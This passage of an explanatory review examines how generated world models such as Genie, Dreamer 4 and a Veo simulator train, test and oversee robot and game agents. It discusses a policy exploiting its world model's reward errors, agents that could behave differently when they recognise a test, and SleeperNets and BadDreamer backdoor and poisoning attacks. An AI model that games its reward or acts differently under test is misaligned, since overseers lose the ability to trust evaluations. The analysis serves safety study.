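Across the two tasks, successes in 60 attempts rose from 12 to 23 after the first round and to 31 after the second. The 95 per cent interval for the total gain is about 15 to 48 percentage points, so the overall improvement is very probably real, but the increase from 23 to 31 could be due to chance. The team restarted reinforcement learning from the cloned policy in the second round, so any gain over the first round came from the better world model rather than from longer training.

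The study did not test behaviour cloning with the robot's own successful attempts as new demonstrations. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from imagined practice and how much from additional real data.

The team also tested the method on six of LIBERO's simulated robot tasks. Practice in the video model raised the average success rate from 83 to 96 per cent. After practice in LIBERO itself, policies reached about 99 per cent, though that average covers larger sets of tasks. The team left out the longest tasks because the generated video became too blurred after about 300 frames.

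*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a gain of about the same size on a physical robot. Averaged over four tasks, its policy succeeded in 43.4 per cent of attempts after training on demonstrations and 75.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. π0.5, a strong existing policy from the company Physical Intelligence, reached 61.4 per cent. The reinforcement learning uses feedback from a world model to align the robot's actions with the visual outcomes it predicts. This can be done without practising whole attempts in generated video, so the result is better evidence for world-model feedback in general than for imagination training.

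### Genie 4 and a plan in captions

Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4 belongs in a different category. The simulation receives Gemini 4 Argon's plan as captions. In one demonstration, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo plays draughts in the simulation.

DeepMind doesn't report training a policy in this experiment or testing one on a physical robot. In *World-VLA-Loop*, the world model receives the gripper's position and orientation at every step, and whether it is open or closed. A caption describing Apollo moving a piece forward leaves out how the fingers should grip the piece.

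The experiment might still help check whether a plan makes sense, such as whether the robot has to clear the table before setting out the board. A second network could also try to infer movements from the generated video, as Mirror's action model does in Minecraft. Google DeepMind calls the result an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", which describes a possible use.

The table sorts these experiments, together with WoVR and Dreamer 4, by where the agent trained and where researchers tested it.

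| Experiment | Training in a generated world | Where researchers tested the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA in Genie 3 | none reported | Genie 3 worlds |
| SIMA 2, finding landmarks | none | Genie 3 worlds |
| SIMA 2, self-improvement | yes | other Genie 3 worlds |
| Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon | none reported | no test reported |
| WoVR | yes | a conventional simulator |
| Dreamer 4 | yes | real Minecraft |
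| *World-VLA-Loop* | yes | a physical robot |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | feedback from a world model | a physical robot |

### The argument that generated worlds remove a limit

DeepMind expects much more from generated worlds than these results show. On its Genie 4 page, it describes the ability to explore "an unlimited range of realistic environments" as a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its announcement, quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, the company refers to "infinitely variable simulations" for training robots and agents. The SIMA Team traces the idea to one of its members, Jeff Clune, who suggested in 2019 that an agent could keep learning indefinitely if a neural network supplied it with every kind of environment.

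The argument behind these statements has four premises:

1. Agents need varied environments to practise in, and such environments are scarce.
2. Generated worlds are accurate enough for practice.
3. Skills learned in generated worlds carry over to real ones.
4. The computing cost is bearable.

If all four are true of the same system, generated worlds remove a limit on what agents can learn. Evidence that one model offers great variety and another trains agents in skills that transfer does not show that any model does both.

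### Whether varied environments are scarce

It is easy to argue that real-world experience is scarce for robots. Besides supervision and resets, each real attempt takes time, equipment and energy, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, and a failure can leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its plan. Mint estimates that a robot shopkeeper would need billions of hours of experience.

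Games are less scarce, but DeepMind had only ten training environments for SIMA 2. It licensed the commercial games among them, paid people to play them and wrote programs to recognise success on the screen. Genie 3, by contrast, can generate a new world from a one-sentence written description.

An agent may need little practice, however, when its environment exists as a program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of several environments, including StarCraft battles, grid puzzles and simple physical control tasks. The agent studied the rules and wrote programs to choose its actions. These programs matched or outperformed policies from conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and in some tasks the agent needed no trial runs. The benchmarks are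 well known, so GPT-6 Astra had probably encountered them in its training data. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of practice matters less in games and software than in physical settings such as kitchens, which have no source code to read.

An agent that can only walk and look around will also learn few skills, even from an endless supply of worlds. The tasks in SIMA 2's Genie 3 experiment mostly involved just these actions. Genie 4 adds characters that speak and react, but it has difficulty with several independent agents in one scene, which limits what an agent could learn there about working with others.

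### Whether they are accurate enough

*World-VLA-Loop* measured the accuracy its training depended on by giving the model the movements from 50 real attempts at each task and comparing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The reward network correctly classified 94 per cent of the cup attempts and 78 per cent of the cube attempts.

Even a fairly accurate model can produce many false successes when the policy is weak. Let $p$ be the policy's real success rate and $e$ the probability that the model reports the wrong outcome, and assume that this probability is the same for successes and failures. For the cube, the cloned policy had $p=0.267$ and the model $e=0.22$. The share of rewarded attempts that would really have failed is then

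$$\frac{(1-p)\,e}{(1-p)\,e+p\,(1-e)}=\frac{0.161}{0.161+0.208}\approx 44\%$$

The policy improved anyway. Its expected reward in the model is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r]=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

which still rises with the real success rate as long as $e$ is below one half. With $e=0.22$, a real improvement of 10 percentage points raises the imagined reward by only 5.6, so errors of this sort make learning slower without sending it in the wrong direction.

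This reasoning holds only if the errors are spread at random, and in the cube task they weren't. After the first round, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, which the world model rewarded because it could not yet predict the result of that movement accurately. This is a documented case of model exploitation on a physical robot task, although the policy still outperformed the cloned one overall.

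DeepMind has published no comparable measurement for Genie. Wu and colleagues warn against assuming that a model that does well on particular video tasks has a consistent or general model of the world. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes a similar point about agents that practise with inaccurate physics.

### Whether skills carry over

The robot results and Dreamer 4 show that skills learned in a world model can carry over to the real robot or game. In each case, though, researchers trained the world model on recordings of the same robot or game in which they tested the policy. The model from *World-VLA-Loop* needed recordings of about 100 attempts at each task. It simulates one arm, one camera position and a few objects, so it offers hardly any of the variety that makes generated worlds attractive.

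Genie 3 can generate varied worlds, but there has been no test of whether skills learned in them transfer outside them. SIMA 2's gains in natural worlds after practice in urban ones are encouraging, because to an agent a forest looks almost nothing like a shopping street. But the controls, the simulated physics and the judge stayed the same, and all three would change with a physical robot.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues explain that these changes matter because a robot can recognise a new cup without being able to grip it, and one arm may be unable to make a movement that another can. The SIMA Team suggests that its agent, SIMA 2, could eventually control a robot through a keyboard and mouse. That might be enough to drive a wheeled robot down a corridor. To pick up a cup, someone would still have to build a controller that turns key presses into finger movements, and SIMA 2 has not been trained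 on the forces involved.

Agents could plausibly gain both variety and transfer by practising in many generated worlds, then adapting to a particular robot with a small amount of real data. *World-VLA-Loop* took a similar approach with its world model, training it on 23 simulated tasks and then adapting it to two real ones. None of these studies shows that a policy benefits in the same way from practice in Genie.

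### Whether the computing cost is bearable

Training in a generated world is probably worthwhile for a single robot task. In *World-VLA-Loop*, adapting the world model takes about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning takes 25 to 35 hours. One machine generates a batch of 24-frame sequences in about 6 seconds, so a typical attempt of 220 frames takes about a minute. That isn't much faster than a real arm, but the machine runs several attempts at once, nobody has to put objects back between attempts, and no objects get broken.

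The computation needed grows quickly for an agent meant to learn everything. Assuming the machine has eight processors, reinforcement learning takes around 200 to 280 processor-hours per task, so training a thousand tasks separately would take at least 200,000. A single policy might learn many tasks together with less computation, but the study didn't try this.

Genie's costs are harder to judge because the SIMA 2 paper doesn't report how many attempts the agent made in Genie 3 or how much they cost. In real time, a million one-minute attempts run one after another would take almost two years. A thousand parallel sessions would finish them in 17 hours, but each session would need its own computing power.

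### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

LeCun objects to predicting detail that no decision depends on, because it takes computation and gives a model more opportunities to be wrong. According to Mint, he also points out that many AI systems will have to work with personnel systems, legal documents and the like, where a realistic picture of a room doesn't help. Important decisions often concern events hours or days away, while current world models mainly predict the next moment. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to develop his alternative, JEPA, at his own company.

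One recent experiment suggests that predicting video is useful, at least during training. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) compares two versions of π0.5 trained on the same 400 demonstrations, one of them with an additional network that predicted future video. Across four tasks on a physical robot, the version trained with video prediction succeeded in 49 of 80 attempts, and the ordinary version in 34 of 80. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is wide, roughly 4 to 34 percentage points, but lies above zero.

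This is evidence against the view that video prediction doesn't help a policy learn. It doesn't refute LeCun, because the experiment included no version that predicts abstract features, which might have done as well or better. The real-robot tests in *Achieve What You Imagined* included a policy of that kind, VLA-JEPA, which scored below 43.4 per cent. But that is one implementation under one training procedure, and the policies also differed in other ways.

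Whether a world model needs to generate pictures depends partly on the agent that uses it. Dreamer 4's policy works from the model's internal features, so it can train without decoded pictures. SIMA 2 was built to play ordinary games from the screen, so Genie has to generate pictures for it.

### Must capable agents contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's *regret*, which is how far its success falls short of the best possible policy's. It also shows that one can recover the model from the agent's policy and goals.

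An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. Suppose a lever opens a door with fixed probability $p$, and an agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls. One is that the door opens at most $k$ times, and the other is that it opens more than $k$ times. The best choice is the more likely goal, so an agent that chooses well will switch goals when $k$ is close to $100\,p$. If it switches at $k = 70$, an observer can infer that $p$ is about 0.7 without pulling the lever or looking inside the agent. An agent that chose without regard to $p$ would often pick the less likely goal.

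A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments with randomness and to those the agent can only partly see. This matters for robots and for games like Minecraft, where walls hide most of the world.

The theorem gives reason to expect that broadly capable agents will know how their environment works, even if nobody trained a separate world model for them. It leaves the source of this knowledge open, so an agent could acquire it from real practice, recordings or ordinary games. The knowledge can also be implicit in the agent's policy, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes, and an implicit model need not be able to generate frames. The same paper notes that a model only has to capture the properties its purpose requires. This fits LeCun's position at least as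 well as DeepMind's.

The theorem also shows that a capable agent has a world model, but the case for Genie depends on the converse, that access to a good world model makes an agent capable. Genie 4 may predict the movement of water very well, but it pursues no goals, and an agent placed in a river it generates would still have to learn to swim.

### Turning recorded knowledge into skill

Agents need practice because knowing how a world works doesn't make them able to act in it. The SIMA Team gave its tasks to ordinary Gemini models that had no training on key presses. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the stronger Gemini Pro in 7.0 per cent. These models can describe how to build a campfire, but they could hardly operate the game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is a clearer example because it had the complete rules from the start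 but became strong only by playing against itself.

Imagination training can make a policy more reliable than the players in the recordings its world model learned from. For example, if one player finds iron and another smelts it, the policy can practise both in the world model until it does them more reliably than the average player. Dreamer 4 became better at smelting this way without any new recordings.

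But practice in a fixed model cannot add information about the real environment. If $E$ is the unknown environment, $D$ the recordings, $\hat p$ the world model trained on them and $\pi$ the policy trained in that model, each depends on the real environment only through the one before it:

$$E\to D\to\hat p\to\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(E;\pi)\le I(E;\hat p)\le I(E;D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result is called the data processing inequality. $D$ has to cover everything from the real environment that went into the system, including the generator's original training video and any human judgements behind the rewards. With a model like Genie, $D$ may be enormous, so an agent could learn a great deal before reaching the limit.

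The limit still matters for particular facts. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out that an image may show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how the object responds. In a generated world, the push reveals only what the model predicts from similar objects. If the recordings contain both full and empty cups, an agent could learn from imagined practice to test a cup gently before lifting it, but not whether a particular cup is full. Mint's example is a broken freezer at the back of a shop. Practice in a generated copy of the shop would not reveal the fault, because no camera has recorded it.

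In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with an environment, because there is a limit to what they can learn from human data. Sutton's earlier Dyna architecture already combined real and imagined steps. The responses in a generated world come from a model trained on recorded data, so even unlimited interaction there exposes the agent only to what the model has already learned. The agent gets new evidence only when it acts outside the model and the results are used in training.

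*World-VLA-Loop* measured the effect of including recordings of near misses in the training data. With them, the outcomes in the generated video matched the real ones in 90 per cent of attempts on the physical robot's tasks, compared with 54 per cent without them. The policy that moved in front of the cube could have kept making the same mistake if it had continued training in the first model. The team corrected the model with recordings of that policy controlling the real arm.

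## Testing and overseeing agents with generated worlds

Developers can also test a trained policy in a generated world. They start the policy from a camera image, let it act inside the world model and count how often it succeeds. A real trial needs a robot and somebody to reset the table, and a test with a knife or a person's hand in the scene may be too dangerous. Conventional simulators avoid the danger but have trouble with soft objects, and someone has to rebuild each real scene in them by hand, as *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out.

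According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a test of policies in a generated world has to preserve their ranking, success rates and risks. So far the evidence is strongest for rankings and weakest for risks.

### Gemini robots in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests robot policies in generated video. The researchers further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes a picture of the scene and a sequence of robot poses, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show.

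The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Each version chooses one second of movement at a time. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into a lunch bag. Varying the object positions and the instructions, some of which were misspelt or in another language, gave 80 combinations. People watched the eight-second videos and marked each as a success or a failure. The team also ran the policies on real robots from the same starting scenes. These runs and later tests took more than 1,600 real trials.

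The simulator ranked the eight policies well, and policies with higher predicted success rates generally had higher real ones. But the predicted rates were too low. The team measured agreement in two ways. One is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The other is the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which penalises the simulator for putting two policies in the wrong order:

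$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot w_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 50 and 20 per cent of real attempts, and a simulator predicts 30, 40 and 10 per cent. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is $(0.1+0.1+0)/3$, or 0.067. The correlation is 0.84. A team that relied on this simulator would choose the second-best policy and expect it to fail more often than it does, even though both scores look good.

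In a second experiment, the team used an image editor to change the scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo then generated the views from the other three cameras. To check the predictions, the team built the same scenes with real objects.

For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would affect it least, a new background more, and a new object most. Across these changes, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. If both figures cover only the four kinds of change, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to nearly 1, so the correlation could be due to chance. The predicted order is stronger evidence because the team confirmed it on a real robot.

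The videos also helped explain failures. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training data. A success rate alone would not have shown that the robot moved properly but reached for the wrong object.

### Predictions that are too high

Other simulators make policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing world models often showed a completed task after a grasp that had failed. The line that best fits their predictions is

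$$\hat R=0.919\,R+0.087$$

where $R$ is the success rate in a conventional simulator and $\hat R$ the rate in generated video. A policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, while one at 90 per cent would rise only to 91. The weakest policies therefore gain the most. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

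*ProWorld* (2026) addresses the same problem by training on simulated failures. Its model also predicts the positions of the robot's joints, which many policies need as input along with camera images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement, with a correlation of 0.983 across six policies.

| Study | Policies | Does the policy react to generated images? | Compared with | Result |
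|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | yes | real robots | good ranking, success rates too low |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 | no, its movements are fixed beforehand | a conventional simulator | average error of 7.08 points |
| *ProWorld* | 3 | yes | real robots | correlation of 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | no, its movements are fixed beforehand | real robots | correlation of 0.983 |

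The third column affects how to interpret the last one. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model receives the opening image and the policy's whole sequence of movements, and GPT-5 judges the resulting video. The movements appear to come from the real trials. If so, the result shows that the model can predict where known movements lead, but not that a policy would make the same movements in response to generated images. A developer would also have to run the real trial first to obtain the movements.

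A simulator that evaluates one group of policies accurately may not do so for the next. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that gets into new situations or has learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A policy newly trained in imagination may well do both.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator for *red teaming*, a deliberate search for harmful behaviour. They generated pairs of a scene and a request, and a Gemini model kept only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, such as a sharp knife. The danger had to be impossible to recognise from the scene or the request alone. Either something had to be ambiguous, such as which of two bottles the user meant, or a person had to be within the robot's reach.

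The team left out requests that are plainly dangerous from the start, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate filter can reject those without simulating anything. In the remaining cases, safety depends on how the robot moves.

In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The policy moved the gripper to the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it, which could have broken the screen. When the team set up both scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

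The team used the simulator to reach these two findings about a real robot without putting anyone's hand at risk. The two cases don't show how many dangers the search missed, and Choromanski and colleagues report no rate of missed dangers or false alarms. Measuring missed dangers would require the hazardous real tests that the method is meant to avoid.

The simulator's weaknesses also limit the search. Contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Because the videos last only eight seconds, the search cannot find a hazard that takes a minute to develop, such as a pan left on a hot stove.

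### Rare events on the road

On 6 February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced a world model built on Genie 3 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo explains in *The Waymo World Model* (2026) that most driving simulators learn only from a fleet's own recordings. Genie 3 has learned from a much wider range of video, so it can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

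Waymo's cars use cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the company trained the model further to generate lidar data that matches the pictures. Engineers can control a simulation by setting the car's steering and speed, by positioning roads, signals and other road users, and by writing instructions about things like the weather. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car would have detected in the same place.

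Engineers can use a generated world to replay a recorded drive with a different decision. If the car gave way to another vehicle, they can simulate what would have happened if it had driven on. A 3D reconstruction of the drive breaks down if the new route departs too far from the recorded one, because no camera filmed what the car would then pass. Waymo's model generates the missing views. The outcome also depends on what the other driver would have done, which no recording contains.

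The announcement gives no figures on how closely the simulations match real driving. Such figures would be hardest to obtain for the rare events that are the model's main appeal. Engineers can compare generated and real lidar data for an ordinary junction, but if no Waymo car has recorded an elephant, they have no real data against which to check a generated one. The dashcam conversions have a firmer basis, since at least the visible scene is real.

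A simulated elephant can still be useful. If the car fails to brake for it, engineers have found a possible fault to investigate by other means. They learn much less if the car brakes correctly, because a real elephant might reflect laser light differently or move in a way the model didn't predict.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 simulated runs without a failure. If its failure rate in the simulator is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that still fits the result:

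$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003$$

With 95 per cent confidence, the simulated failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A robot that makes 500 grasps a day could still fail more than once a day at the upper limit. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge missed one failure in five, the limit would rise to about 0.37 per cent.

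The real failure rate has a second part:

$$p_{\text{real}}=p_{\text{can simulate}}+p_{\text{cannot simulate}}$$

Test runs without failures put an upper limit only on the rate of failures that the simulator can produce, and only if it produces them as often as they really happen. Suppose a robot drops a cup in one of every 100 real attempts because the cup is wet, and the world model has learned only from dry cups. A thousand real attempts would produce about ten drops, but even a million simulated attempts would produce none. A tester who extended the simulated test from a thousand runs to a million would become more confident without learning anything about wet cups.

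Real trials can correct some of a simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, and use the difference to adjust a much larger number of simulated runs:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the simulated result of a trial, $Y$ the real one, $N$ the number of additional simulated runs and $n$ the number of pairs. If the policy succeeds in 88 per cent of the pairs in simulation but only 80 per cent in reality, the simulation overestimates success by 8 percentage points. A success rate of 90 per cent in the additional runs is therefore corrected to $90-8=82$ per cent.

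This saved 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials needed for an equally precise result. Badithela and colleagues used a conventional physics simulator, but the same calculation works for generated video. The saving is modest because the simulator has to predict individual trials. If real and simulated results vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$ from trial to trial, a very large number of simulated runs changes the variance of the estimate from $\sigma^2/n$ to

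$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

which is an improvement only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. A saving of 25 per cent corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.63. The correlation of 0.983 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* compares the average scores of whole policies, which can agree even when the simulator often gets single trials wrong.

The correction also does little for rare failures. If a fault that the simulator cannot produce affects one in 1,000 real attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will not appear in any of 50 paired trials.

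### Practice without damage

A world model used for training has other advantages for an overseer. In their survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits during both learning and operation. Training in imagination removes most of the physical danger from learning, which is partly why Hafner and colleagues chose offline data.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that imagined practice makes operation safer as well, because developers can improve a policy thoroughly before deploying it. By contrast, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that an agent trained where mistakes have no consequences may learn that aggressive trial and error is the best strategy, and then keep using it where mistakes are irreversible.

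Both are arguments, and which one applies depends largely on the reward. A robot trained like Dreamer 4, with rewards only for completed tasks, would lose no reward for knocking over a glass on its way to a cup, unless the accident delayed it. The penalty for departing from human behaviour would discourage the accident only if people rarely move like that. Developers can also subtract a penalty for collisions, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on these models, warns that penalising collisions alone overlooks spills, drops and excessive force. The world model also has to predict an accident correctly for a penalty for that accident to apply.

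A reviewer can confirm from the training records that an untrained policy never controlled a robot. The records don't cover the finished policy's first contact with a real object, when any error it has learned can do damage. *World-VLA-Loop* also needed recordings of failed attempts by a real arm, so some risky behaviour had already taken place.

### Watching imagined rollouts

Dreamer 4's decoder can turn an imagined rollout into video, so a reviewer can see what kind of world the policy practised in. The video may show a cup sticking to a gripper that has missed the handle. It may also show the policy repeating a strange movement that earns a reward, as happened with the cube in *World-VLA-Loop*.

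Sampling makes this manageable. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a particular fault, about 3,000 randomly chosen rollouts give a 95 per cent chance of including it. With rollouts of 15 steps at 20 frames a second, that is less than 40 minutes of video. The reviewer still has to notice the fault, and a 0.75-second clip gives little context.

The video does not show what caused the policy's choice. In Dreamer 4, the decoder produces the video from the latent, while the policy head chooses actions from features computed elsewhere in the transformer. Two moments that look alike on screen can thus lead to different actions. A robot that stops in front of a person in every video may have learned to stop for people, or to stop at the yellow line on the floor where people stood in the recordings. Wang and colleagues similarly note that in models with compact latent states, information about a hazard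 can be hard to audit or may have been lost in compression.

A reviewer can separate the two explanations by changing the scene, for example by removing the yellow line from the opening picture and checking whether the policy still stops. World models make such experiments easy because every run can start from the same moment. A reviewer can also train a *probe*, a small network that predicts a fact, such as the person's position, from the policy's features. Wang and colleagues regard probes as a diagnosis only. A probe can show that the features contain the information, but a controlled change is needed to find out whether that information tracks the real situation and affects the decision.

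### Examining the reward model

It can be hard to establish exactly what human trainers rewarded. Dreamer 4's reward head, by contrast, is a network that a reviewer can run on recordings with known outcomes. The reviewer can count how often it rewards a failure, as *World-VLA-Loop* did with its own reward network, and look for patterns among the mistakes.

Such a test covers only the situations in the recordings. The trained policy may produce situations in which the reward head makes other mistakes, so the reviewer would have to repeat the test on rollouts from that policy, with people judging the outcomes. The test also can't reveal a missing goal. A reward head that recognises a cup on a plate with perfect accuracy doesn't measure whether the robot scratched the table.

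The reward head is also not fully independent of the policy head. In Dreamer 4, both use features from the same transformer, so if the transformer doesn't represent a crack in the cup, neither head can take it into account. Wang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, a single fault that makes several components fail at once. A second reward model with its own network and training data would be a better check, though it would cost more to build.

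### Skill without interactions to log

In experiments, imagination training made Dreamer 4 better at Minecraft without a single step in the real game. This arguably makes oversight harder, because someone who estimated an agent's skill from its hours of play would have recorded zero hours before and after imagination training and missed the improvement.

Imagination training leaves other traces. It uses a large amount of computation, and the developer can save copies of the policy as it learns. The developer can also keep the opening clips, random numbers and model weights needed to regenerate the rollouts later. These records would help an internal reviewer or an auditor with access to them, but not an outside observer who can only watch robots or count requests to a game server. Regular tests of saved policies would measure the change in skill more directly than any log of interactions.

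### Training and testing in the same model

If a policy is trained and tested in the same world model, an error in the model can raise its scores in both training and testing. In the cube task from *World-VLA-Loop*, for example, a test in the world model would have counted the policy's mistaken movement in front of the cube as a success.

Wang and colleagues write that a simulated test is only as good as the evaluator's independence from the system it tests and its coverage of the conditions in which the system will operate. Suppose two world models each mispredict 10 per cent of hazards, and their errors are unrelated. If a policy is trained in one and tested in the other, only 1 per cent of hazards will be mispredicted in both training and testing. If the same model is used for both, the figure is 10 per cent.

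Two models from different teams may not be fully independent, because they can start from the same video generator or learn from similar footage, in which accidents are rare. In the Veo study, the first set of test scenes resembled the data used to train both the policies and the simulator. Waymo describes its world model both as a way to prepare its driving system and as a safety benchmark, but does not explain in its announcement how far it separates the two uses.

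An attacker could deliberately create a shared blind spot. Wang and colleagues describe BadDreamer, a 2026 attack that adds poisoned examples to a world model's training data so that the model leaves objects out of its predictions. If a developer trained and tested a robot in such a model, the missing objects would be absent from both training and testing.

The judge can also be a shared weakness, as Gemini may have been when SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3. Wang and colleagues recommend that every test report name its *oracle*, the source used to judge whether an outcome was correct or safe, and state what it cannot detect. Human reviewers, written rules, conventional simulators and AI judges each miss different problems.

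### Agents that can tell the world is generated

A policy may behave differently in a test, even unintentionally, because it can distinguish generated scenes from real ones. Generated images may flicker, drift or have slightly wrong textures, which may make a policy trained on real camera images less accurate. The test would then underestimate the policy's real-world performance. This may have contributed to the low success rates in the Veo simulator, although unrealistic contact between objects could also explain them.

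The more worrying possibility is an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test and differently at other times. For generated worlds, this concern is inferred from what the agent could detect. Visual faults are one possible clue. Another is SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind adds to all of Genie 4's video and audio so that software can identify them as generated. A network that receives the pictures could in principle learn to detect the watermark, though there is no particular reason for it to do so unless the watermark helps it earn a reward.

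Wang and colleagues cite an attack called SleeperNets, in which researchers tampered with a policy's training so that it performed normally until a chosen signal appeared, then took an action the attacker had selected. This shows that a policy can pass ordinary tests and still behave differently in special circumstances. But the attackers planted that behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a policy would develop it by itself.

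A tester could check the first condition by training a probe to tell real scenes from generated ones using only the policy's features. If the probe did no better than chance, the policy would be less likely to have the information it needs to behave differently in the two. If the probe succeeded, the tester would still need paired real and simulated trials to see whether the policy's behaviour changed.

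Generated worlds offer stronger isolation for agents that work with software. A language agent may be able to reach real systems through a misconfigured test environment, whereas a wholly generated world has no connection to them, provided the agent can act only through the world model. But current world models don't reproduce the software these agents use. Genie 4 still has trouble with legible text, and an agent that edits files needs every character to be correct and to stay the same when it reopens the file.

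### Safety statements and general guidance

The responsibility statement on Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page is mainly about what people might generate. It describes internal evaluations meant to prevent harmful content, early access for trusted testers, and the watermark. The same page presents the model as a way to train and test agents, but the statement does not explain how to check an agent trained in it.

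More general guidance, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, can cover some of this. Wang and colleagues cite the framework as support for documenting a system's intended use, measuring its performance and controlling it after deployment, but they add that it can't replace tests of the particular system.

Their own proposals are more specific to world models. Before releasing a new version, a developer would test it on a fixed set of ordinary and difficult scenarios, then try it in limited use without full control, and keep the old version ready in case the new one performs worse. A change to the world model can also invalidate earlier safety results even if the policy hasn't changed. For example, if an updated model predicts braking distances differently, engineers need to retest the safety margins they set with the old model.
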